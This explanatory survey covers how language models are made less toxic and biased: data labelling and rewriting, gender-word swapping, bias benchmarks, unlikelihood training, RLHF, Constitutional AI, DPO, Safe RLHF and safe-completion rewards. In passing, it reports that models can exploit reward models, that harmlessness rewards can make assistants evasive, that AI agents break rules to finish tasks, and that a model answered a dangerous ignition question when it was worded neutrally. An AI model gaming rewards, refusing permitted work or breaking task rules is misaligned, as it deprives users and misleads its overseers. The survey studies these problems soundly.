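All these experiments used models far smaller than current products. Each 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Safety Pretraining* took about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations to pretrain, and Reflection AI's Beam took about 500 times as many. Even the models in *Alignment Pretraining* used less than a hundredth of Beam's compute.

Labelling has the strongest evidence of use at product scale. Korbak and colleagues cite the technical report on PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the developers of current products label or rewrite harmful text.

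The compute needed for rewriting is unlikely to be an obstacle. A model with 8 billion parameters uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so it needs about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations to write 100 billion tokens. That is a quarter of the compute for pretraining a Safety Pretraining model, but only about 0.05% of the compute for pretraining Beam. Labelling takes even less compute because a small classifier can do it.

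It is harder to predict whether the benefits would be as large. Prabhumoye and colleagues' labels reduced toxicity somewhat more at 8.3 billion parameters than in the smaller models. Li, Tang and colleagues found that their method still worked best at 4 billion parameters. However, they also found that larger models learned to recognise unsafe text much better from post-training alone, which leaves less for pretraining to add. Commercial post-training is also far more extensive than anything in these studies. *Alignment Pretraining*, for instance, used example replies and preference training but none of the reinforcement learning that leading developers now rely on.

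## Does balancing the training data remove social bias?

Toxicity filters leave polite sentences in the training data, and a model can still learn from those sentences that nurses are usually "she" and engineers usually "he". Developers can balance such associations in the data by swapping words, reweighting examples or adding text. This often lowers a model's score on bias tests, usually by a few points. There is much less evidence that it changes the model's longer writing or its decisions about people, and hardly any of the research measures abuse.

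### Swapping "he" and "she"

The best-known method is counterfactual data augmentation. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), the method uses a two-way dictionary of gendered words, such as he and she or actor and actress. A program copies each sentence that contains one of these words, swaps the gendered words in the copy, and adds the copy to the training data. For example, if the data contains "The nurse said she was tired", the program adds "The nurse said he was tired".

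Suppose a collection has 1,000 sentences that refer to a nurse with a pronoun, and 900 of them use "she". A model that learned only from these counts would give "she" a probability of 90%. Three methods bring that down to 50%:

| Method | Sentences | Nurse with "she" | Nurse with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Add a swapped copy of each | 2,000 | 900 + 100 = 1,000 | 100 + 900 = 1,000 |
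| Swap a random half | 1,000 | 450 + 50 = 500 | 50 + 450 = 500 |
| Reweight | 1,000 | 900 × 0.56 = 500 | 100 × 5 = 500 |

Swapping gendered words needs no list of occupations, because it balances the pronouns around every other word in the sentence too. But it changes only the words in its dictionary, so if the sentence about the nurse mentions maternity leave, the copy still does.

### Where swapping fails

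Even English pronouns are hard to swap automatically. "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him", so a program has to work out the grammatical role of each "her". *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives this example and adds that a passage about Queen Elizabeth must not become one about King Elizabeth. The original method avoids this by leaving gendered words unchanged when they refer to someone named in the text, but those passages then stay unbalanced. An alternative is to swap first names too. Some swaps also produce sentences that make no sense, and *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example "he has hot flashes because of menopause".

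In languages with grammatical gender, a program that swaps gendered words must also change the articles, adjectives and other words that agree with them. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) avoids this by swapping the words in English and running the result through an ordinary translation system. This is a rough solution because the translation system may reintroduce its own bias.

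Many groups have no paired words to swap. A word list that swaps "he" and "she" leaves out people who use "they", so *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) adds sentences with singular "they" to the training data of a grammar checker. For religion, researchers have swapped "church" with "mosque", but this can produce a story about a bishop in a mosque, which teaches a model little about Muslims.

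Language models can write better swaps than a dictionary. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, trained one because dictionary swapping produces ungrammatical text and misses unlisted words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* tested a similar method, in which a model rewrites the training text, randomly changing references to gender and race. This lowered bias scores more than dictionary swapping did and slightly improved the trained model's language ability.

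### Reweighting and adding text

Reweighting leaves the text as it is and changes how much each example counts. With $N$ examples from $K$ groups, of which $n_g$ belong to group $g$, each example from that group gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{N}{K\,n_g}.$$

For the nurses, this gives weights of 1,000 / (2 × 900) ≈ 0.56 for "she" and 1,000 / (2 × 100) = 5 for "he". Each male nurse now counts nine times as much as each female nurse, but the training data still describes the same 100 men. Leaving out some examples from the larger group has much the same effect but leaves less text to train on.

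Adding new text about under-represented groups can teach a model things that swapping words in existing sentences or reweighting them cannot, and it could replace some of what toxicity filters remove. It is harder, though, because someone has to find or write the text. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still lists word swapping as a primary technique for balancing data.

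### How bias benchmarks work

Most studies judge the result with one of a few standard tests. StereoSet gives a model a sentence with a gap, such as "our housekeeper is ...", and three possible endings: a stereotype ("Mexican"), its opposite ("American") and nonsense ("computer"). The stereotype score $S$ is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score $L$ is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful ending to nonsense. Some studies combine the two as

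$$L \times \frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}.$$

CrowS-Pairs compares two sentences that differ in a few words, such as a claim that people who live in trailers are alcoholics and the same claim about people who live in mansions. It is also scored out of 100, with 50 as ideal. BBQ describes a social situation and asks a question about it. If the text mentions an old man and a young man but does not reveal which one is bad with computers, the right answer is that there is not enough information to tell.

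Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, point out that a model choosing at random would get a perfect score of 50 on StereoSet. A score of 50 therefore does not prove that a model is fair, and anything that damages a model can make it look less biased. Across 16 standard models in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, language ability and bias scores had a correlation of 0.75, so models with better language ability also tended to look more biased.

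The tests are also narrow. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs rely on North American crowdworkers' ideas of stereotypes, and *SCOPE* (2026) notes that CrowS-Pairs has only about 1,500 sentences, all of them statements rather than prompts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) rebalanced the benchmarks, and the scores of some models trained on swapped text shifted by several points.

### Bias that stays recoverable

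An early warning came from research on word vectors, an older technology that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. One debiasing method found a "gender direction" $g$, roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and removed it from the vector $v$ of every neutral word:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g.$$

After debiasing, the vector for "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the bias was gone. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and had a program sort them into two clusters by their vectors alone. The clusters matched the words' original bias 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards, compared with about 50% by chance. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words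 and had it predict the bias of 4,000 others. Its accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 88.9% after debiasing.

The bias survived because "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A program that screens job applications could learn from such words to favour men, even without using pronouns. Gonen and Goldberg found the same problem in vectors trained from the start to keep gender separate, but they did not test balanced text. Swapping pronouns should affect more than one direction because it changes the sentences a model learns from. But nurses and receptionists would still appear in similar contexts, so some of the old grouping would probably remain.

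### Testing swapped text on language models

Meade and colleagues compared five debiasing methods on four language models. To test word swapping, they trained existing models further on Wikipedia sentences with gendered, racial or religious terms swapped. The table shows stereotype scores before and after this training for GPT-2 and for BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words in sentences.

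| Test and type of bias | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 60.3 → 59.6 | 62.7 → 64.0 |
| StereoSet, race | 57.0 → 56.7 | 58.9 → 57.3 |
| StereoSet, religion | 59.7 → 58.4 | 63.3 → 63.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 57.3 → 56.1 | 56.9 → 56.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 62.3 → 56.7 | 59.7 → 60.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 62.9 → 60.0 | 62.9 → 51.4 |

BERT improved on all six measures, mostly by very little. GPT-2 improved on two, stayed the same on one and got worse on three, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose by 17%. The largest improvement was on religion in CrowS-Pairs, which has only 105 examples on that topic. The fall of 11.4 points means that the model changed its preference in a net 12 of them. StereoSet shows no such improvement.

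Self-Debias, the most reliable method in the comparison, does not change the training data. It prompts a model to produce discriminatory text, identifies which words become more probable, and makes those words less probable in the real output.

Swapping may work better if it starts at the beginning of training. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* added swapped copies of sentences to a 100-million-word collection, making it about 59% larger, and trained small BERT-like models on it from scratch. Their bias scores stayed clearly lower than those of a model trained on the original text, and with enough training their language ability almost matched that model's. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so most of the reduction came from the balance, not the extra text. Four training runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

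### Does the benefit reach the finished classifier?

Many companies don't use a pretrained model directly. They fine-tune it for a task, such as sorting job applications, and may hope that a less biased starting model will make fairer decisions. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They fine-tuned it to guess people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies, with the pronouns removed. For each occupation $y$, they compared how often the classifier was right about people described as "she" and as "he":

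$$\frac{P(\text{classified as } y \mid \text{she, occupation } y)}{P(\text{classified as } y \mid \text{he, occupation } y)}.$$

The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to correctly identify male surgeons as it was to identify female surgeons. The researchers then removed gender bias from RoBERTa's internal representations before fine-tuning it. This reduced the model's own preference for "he" or "she" in sentences about occupations, as intended, but the gap for surgeons stayed the same.

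A more drastic experiment skipped pretraining. The resulting classifier was less accurate, but its gaps across the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the pretrained classifier. Since training on the biographies alone produced nearly the same pattern, better-balanced pretraining data could hardly have prevented it.

Balancing the biographies so that each occupation had as many women as men did not help either. The gaps before and after balancing had a correlation of 0.94. Equal counts do not change how people describe male and female surgeons. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports a similar result for speech translation, where models' choice of gender for a word did not closely follow how often each gender appeared with it in the training data.

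Steed and colleagues also trained toxicity classifiers. When they removed every mention of groups such as gay people from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained classifier kept much the same bias against harmless comments about those groups, because it had already learned associations with the word "gay" from the web. The bias disappeared only when the classifier had no pretraining and saw no mentions of these groups in fine-tuning. Developers may therefore have to address both pretraining and fine-tuning, since either can introduce the bias.

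Other research suggests that more of a pretrained model's bias carries over to later tasks. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that debiasing a model before fine-tuning produced less biased classifiers, including for hate speech. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) studied models that get their task from a prompt instead of fine-tuning, as most chatbots do. It found at least a moderate correlation between Llama 3 8B's biases before and after prompting. This makes sense because a prompt does not retrain the model, so more of its original bias remains. Balancing the pretraining data may therefore matter more for chatbots than Steed and colleagues' results suggest.

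### Results from newer models

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (*Rewriting History*, 2025) changed the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its data and intermediate versions. From WinoBias, a test of whether a model can tell which of two workers a pronoun refers to, they picked sentences that the model understood only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. In documents that mentioned the professions in those sentences, they switched the gender of every stereotypical pronoun, then repeated a short stretch of training. The performance gap between stereotypical and other sentences shrank in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female.

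This is good evidence that pronouns in pretraining text cause some of the bias. However, the researchers reversed the stereotype instead of balancing it. They also repeated only 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, all early in pretraining, so later training on ordinary text might undo the change.

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to keep swapping from harming language ability. They had Llama 3 8B rewrite each swapped sentence with more natural context, then discarded the 30% for which the model being trained had the highest uncertainty. The last column uses the combined formula above.

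| Model and training text | Stereotype score | Language score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.0 | 79.9 | 64.0 |
| BERT, swapped | 58.6 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
| BERT, swapped with context | 57.8 | 78.7 | 66.5 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.2 | 77.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-2, swapped | 57.3 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| GPT-2, swapped with context | 56.1 | 75.3 | 66.0 |

Plain swapping made BERT worse overall, because the loss in language ability outweighed a small drop in bias. Adding context avoided most of that loss. Swapping lowered GPT-2's gender score by almost six points in this study but raised it slightly in Meade and colleagues' earlier experiment. The two studies used different text and training, and even their scores for the unmodified GPT-2 differ (its language score was 91 in the earlier study), so it is hard to say which result is more typical. The newest model in the study, Llama 3.2 with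 1 billion parameters, also became less biased on StereoSet, but the researchers did not test it on practical tasks.

They examined generated text most closely by counting the gendered words that GPT-2 considered most likely to come next. Among the top 20, the most common split was 7 male and 13 female before debiasing, and 8 and 12 afterwards. This change was small compared with the improvement in the model's stereotype score. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) measured bias in several realistic writing tasks and found that the results were largely uncorrelated with one another, which is a further reason not to rely on one score.

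Reducing one bias can make another worse. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), training models against gender bias improved the overall results, but in ambiguous situations the models became more biased about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found both helpful and harmful side effects on other biases.

### Decisions about people

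Current models can favour different racial groups. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), Google's Gemma favoured university applicants with white names over those with black names by 15 percentage points. In hiring, Meta's LLaMA 3.2 favoured Asian over white applicants by more than 25 points. A test that counts only familiar stereotypes about minorities could easily miss the second gap. Prompts meant to prevent discrimination did not remove the bias, and two of them increased it in admissions by 45% and 70%.

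Removing gender from the training data, rather than balancing it, worked well in a medical example. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral NeMo on emergency department records. When the researchers made the notes gender-neutral and deleted the field for sex, the gender gap in the model's triage decisions shrank from −0.033 to −0.0005, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and accuracy did not fall.

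Steed and colleagues also removed the pronouns from the biographies they used, but the gaps remained, probably because men and women write different biographies. The triage study was designed to detect the effect of explicit references to a patient's sex, so it is weaker evidence about indirect clues, such as medical history.

None of these studies measured all three of bias scores, open-ended writing and decisions about people in the same current model. When researchers compared two of the three, one often improved while the other improved little or not at all.

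### What balancing does about abuse

Balanced data can still be abusive. If a collection contains the sentence "women are stupid", word swapping adds "men are stupid", and a model trained on both may insult men and women equally. None of the swapping and reweighting experiments above scored generated text for toxicity. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* takes the reverse approach, removing toxic sentences to reduce bias. Having a large model rewrite those sentences politely instead reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

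The main evidence on abuse comes from a different data method, fine-tuning a model on a small set of carefully written answers. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) set out how a model should treat eight sensitive subjects. With help from a professional writer, they then produced 80 answers of 40 to 340 words that followed these positions. Seventy covered broad topics such as science and government policy, and ten covered subjects the model had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful.

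They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on this set. To check whether any well-written text would help, they fine-tuned other models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. The models trained on the 80 answers got the lowest toxicity scores from Perspective, and the comparison models scored between those and the original models. The largest model improved the most, going from the highest toxicity of any size before fine-tuning to the lowest afterwards. Human raters, who did not know which model had written which text, also found that its answers fitted the intended positions better. On most tests of general ability, its accuracy stayed within 1% of the original model's.

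Training on 80 answers probably did not remove what GPT-3 had learned from billions of words. It more likely taught the model to answer sensitive questions in a measured tone. The test favored that behavior because its 40 questions covered the same eight subjects as the training answers, in the same question-and-answer format. The test did not include toxic prompts or attempts to provoke abuse.

The models also completed short descriptions of social groups, and new prejudices replaced some of the old ones. The most typical words for women changed from insults and body parts to "independent", but also to "tomboy". For Jewish people, they changed from derogatory words to "intelligence", which is kinder but still a stereotype. Some of the smaller models still associated Muslims with terrorism.

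## How do harm-reduction objectives work, and how much do they achieve?

Solaiman and Dennison's 80 answers show that a model can learn a good deal by imitation, and it can learn refusals the same way. When about 5% of the fine-tuning examples pair a toxic prompt with a safe refusal, the model often replies safely to about 95% of toxic prompts, according to a 2023 result cited in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). But examples of good replies don't show a model which other replies are bad. Harm-reduction objectives add this information by penalizing certain words, comparing two replies or scoring replies for harm. They have made models much less likely to carry out dangerous requests. There is less evidence that they reduce abusive wording, and the best-documented early gain was small.

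### Lowering the probability of listed words

The most direct method is unlikelihood training, which *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced. At each position $t$ in a text, the developer lists tokens that the model should avoid there, called negative candidates ($C_t$). The model then learns to lower

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\bigr).$$

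The first term is the usual pretraining loss. The second is close to zero when the listed tokens are improbable and grows as they become more probable. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the second term's weight. With $\alpha = 1$, a listed insult with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01.

The penalty has little effect on words that are already unlikely. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token, and the penalty pushes down a listed token's score in proportion to that token's probability. An insult with a 1% chance is pushed down a fiftieth as hard as one with a 50% chance, but a 1% chance per token is still far too high for a chatbot that writes millions of replies.

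The 2019 paper used the method to reduce repetition, so its negative candidates were mostly words that had already appeared in the text. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes another version, in which the model writes its own continuations and is penalized for the phrases it repeats. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) adapted the method to conversation, with different negative candidates for each fault the researchers wanted to correct. A developer could likewise list insults as negative candidates.

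A program can easily find repeated phrases, but abusive ones are harder to list because whether a phrase is abusive often depends on its context. The experiments on repetition and consistency also don't show how much abuse the method would prevent. *IF-GUIDE*, which suppresses the influence of individual tokens during training, is better evidence that targeting single tokens can help.

### Learning a reward from people's choices

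Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs no list of bad words, because people judge whole replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. They worked in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote example replies, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
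2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict their choices.
3. The language model wrote replies to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to get higher scores.

The reward model gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. If people preferred reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, it learns to lower

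$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When one reply scores 1 point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring reply. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a perfect reward model could not have predicted every choice.

In the third step, the language model learns to raise

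$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gave before the third step began. The second term penalises drifting from that starting point. Without it, the model could learn to produce strange replies that the reward model overrates. If the penalty is too strong, the model hardly changes. Ouyang and colleagues got poor ratings with $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 2$, and the best ratings with $\beta$ at about 0.01 to 0.02.

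*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the model that would maximise this objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a polite and an abusive reply start out equally probable and the polite one scores 1 point higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the polite reply would end up $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as the abusive one.

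In theory, RLHF could make abusive output extremely rare but cannot eliminate it. In practice, training stops short of the ideal solution and covers a limited set of prompts, and the reward reflects only what the raters were looking for.

### InstructGPT was less toxic only on request

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, they had raters prioritize helpfulness to the user, even if the request was potentially harmful. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

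The toxicity test used 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread evenly over the toxicity scale, and Perspective scored the continuations. The table shows average scores for the largest models (175 billion parameters). These scores are not comparable with the probabilities of toxicity in earlier sections. "Respectful" and "biased" mean that the prompt also included an instruction to write in that way.

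| Model | No instruction | Respectful | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| After step 1 (imitation) | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, it had an average toxicity score 16% lower than GPT-3's, and the paper's summary reports about 25% fewer toxic outputs. When instructed to be biased, it scored 40% higher than GPT-3. The training had evidently made the model better at following instructions of either kind. Human raters, who judged outputs for 1,729 prompts, also found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 only when it was instructed to be respectful.

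The model trained only by imitation looks best in the first column, but its continuations fitted the prompts least well and raters liked them least, possibly because many were very short or broken.

InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 in social bias. The researchers used pairs of sentences from CrowS-Pairs and Winogender, a test of gender and occupations, and used entropy to measure how evenly each model split its probability between the two sentences. An even split scores 1 bit, complete certainty scores 0, and a lower score counts as more bias. On CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3 scored 0.410 and InstructGPT 0.413, which both correspond to a split of about 92 to 8. With the respectful instruction, GPT-3's score fell to 0.362 and InstructGPT's to 0.243, the latter a split of about 96 to 4. But entropy is the same whichever sentence a model prefers, so a model that always rejected the stereotype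 would also score badly. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern and concluded only that the instructed models were more certain.

Contractors also marked insults to protected groups, such as religious or ethnic minorities, in replies to ordinary customer prompts. Such insults were too rare for the researchers to find a significant difference between models.

The reinforcement learning in RLHF took under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, whereas changing the data filter requires pretraining a new base model. RLHF lowered scores on several standard benchmarks, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning step. They suggested that filtering this text might reduce harmful output further.

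### Rewarding harmlessness directly

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained language models to be harmless as well as helpful, using two sets of comparisons collected at the AI company Anthropic. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies, a practice known as red teaming, and judged which of two replies was more harmful.

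The researchers trained some models on the helpfulness comparisons alone and others on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A later paper from the same company reports that the models trained on both were significantly more harmless. This is better evidence than InstructGPT provides, because all of these models had RLHF and the main difference was the harmlessness data. But red teamers can ask for insults or for dangerous instructions, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from less abusive wording and how much from less compliance with dangerous requests.

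The team also updated its models about once a week and collected comparisons of the new versions' replies, so that the reward model was trained on the kind of replies it had to score. The reward rose roughly with the square root of the drift from the starting model, so doubling the improvement took about four times as much drift. General ability did not suffer overall, and scores rose on almost all of the language tests.

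Rewarding harmlessness can make an assistant evasive. "I can't help with that" is a harmless reply to almost any prompt, and a reward for harmlessness alone gives no extra credit for a more helpful one. The later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), describes an attempt to train a model that explains its objections instead. The method also replaced people's judgements of harm with a model's, based on a short list of written principles.

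The method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful. Suppose a user wants a joke about a colleague's accent. The assistant writes the joke, then criticises and rewrites its reply according to a given principle, such as one against demeaning people. In the rewrite, it might decline to mock the accent and offer a joke about office coffee instead. Fine-tuning on many such rewrites teaches the model to give the better reply the first time. In the second stage, a model picks which of two replies better follows a principle. These choices replace human harm labels in RLHF, while people still judge helpfulness.

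Written principles are easier to inspect and change than thousands of individual judgements, and crowdworkers don't have to read abusive text. But the result depends on how well the judging model applies the principles. A model that mistakes African American English for rudeness would repeat the error in every comparison that includes the dialect.

Anthropic has since gone further in training models on reasons. A Chinese press article, Huxiu's *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026), reports that adding ethical explanations to the training data cut a model's misconduct rate from 22% to 3%, while the usual method cut it only to 15%. In two other experiments, early training on a description of the intended values reduced misbehaviour in unfamiliar tasks from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%. These effects are large, but they concern what AI agents do, such as breaking rules to finish a task, and are little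 evidence about abusive wording.

### Preference training without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) (DPO) made preference training simpler. It starts from the formula for the ideal model $\pi^*$ above. Rearranging that formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, so a separate reward model is no longer necessary. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives

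$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

Each fraction compares a reply's current probability with its probability before training. Training raises the first fraction relative to the second, using ordinary gradient steps on a fixed set of pairs. It uses no reinforcement learning, and the model does not have to generate text during training.

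Take a pair with a polite and an abusive reply, and $\beta = 0.1$. At the start, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the polite reply's log-ratio is +2 and the abusive one's is −3. The polite reply is now about 7 times as probable as at the start, and the abusive one about 20 times less probable. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3)\bigr) = -\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474.$$

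Only the difference between the two log-ratios matters, so quite different changes produce the same loss:

| Log-ratio, polite | Log-ratio, abusive | Loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | Nothing yet |
| +2 | −3 | 0.474 | Polite reply up, abusive reply down |
| +5 | 0 | 0.474 | Polite reply up, abusive reply unchanged |
| −1 | −6 | 0.474 | Both down |

In the third row, the abusive reply is as probable as it was before training. In the last row, some of the lost probability has gone to replies outside the pair, which could also be harmful. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that a model has become less abusive, so developers still have to test what it writes.

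The 2023 paper found that DPO did about as well as PPO-based methods or better, but the comparison was about matching people's preferences in general. For abuse, the benefit can depend heavily on the pretraining data, as the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues showed. (The next section looks at what such training changes inside a model.)

The pairs themselves can also be harmful. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) examined Dolci, a collection of post-training data, and found that some of its preference pairs teach a model to comply with harmful requests. The people or programs that chose between the replies may have preferred the more complete answer. The researchers tried several corrections during DPO. Reward shaping, which adds a term for a chosen behaviour to the objective, worked particularly well. Raising the weight on this term increased refusals, so a developer can adjust it to balance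 safety against other abilities.

### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

When a single reward covers both helpfulness and harm, a reply can score well by being helpful enough to outweigh its harm. Detailed instructions for poisoning someone could score higher than a refusal, because they are very useful to a user who wants them. *Safe RLHF* (2023) avoids this by training two models on separate judgements. A reward model $r$ is trained to predict which reply is more helpful, and a cost model $c$ is trained to predict which is more harmful.

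People also mark each reply as safe or unsafe. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, the cost model uses both kinds of judgement. For a pair in which reply $u$ is more harmful than reply $v$, it learns to lower

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(c(x,u) - c(x,v)\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(s_u\, c(x,u)\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(s_v\, c(x,v)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two replies in the right order. The other two push the cost of unsafe replies above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, which makes zero a natural dividing line.

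The language model then has to get the highest average reward it can while keeping its average cost at or below a limit $d$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the formula that turns this into ordinary training:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\, r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\,\bigr].$$

During training, the weight $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. For example, with $d = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a polite reply with reward 2 and cost −1 scores 2.1, while an abusive reply with reward 3 and cost 4 scores 2.6. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the polite reply scores 2.5 and the abusive one 1.0. Their scores are equal at $\lambda = 0.2$. A developer who combined reward and cost with a fixed weight would have to guess this value, and it would probably be wrong for other prompts.

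*Safe RLHF* applied the method in three rounds to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, and human raters judged the result more helpful and less harmful. The cost model can cover insults as well as crimes because it learns from whatever people mark as harmful.

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still produce some terrible replies. If 99 replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 20, the average is −0.79, which is still below zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists successors that address this and other problems. HC-RLHF replaces the plain average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD compares whole distributions of cost, so that many safe replies cannot offset a few very harmful ones. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, much as DPO simplified RLHF. The paper's own method leaves the model's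 parameters unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model is generating text.

### Judging the reply instead of the request

Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models to answer acceptable requests and refuse the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded question about the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic mixture from 25 metres away. It refused a second prompt that asked for the same information but began by asking how to light the mixture at a distance. The model's response depended on the wording of the request, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

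Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, scores the reply. One reward model rates its safety $s$ from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of the company's policy. Another rates its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, and counts useful alternatives and well-explained refusals as helpful. The reward is the product

$$r = h \times s.$$

OpenAI's policy allows a general overview of how car thieves work but not practical instructions. With invented scores, the replies to a question on this subject might compare as follows:

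| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with one risky detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the two scores gives both the step-by-step instructions and a bare refusal a low reward, so the model does best by being as useful as the policy allows. Adding the scores would give the instructions 1.0, almost as much as the refusal (1.1). Under the policy, the model should politely refuse if a user states an intention to do harm, even when the information is general.

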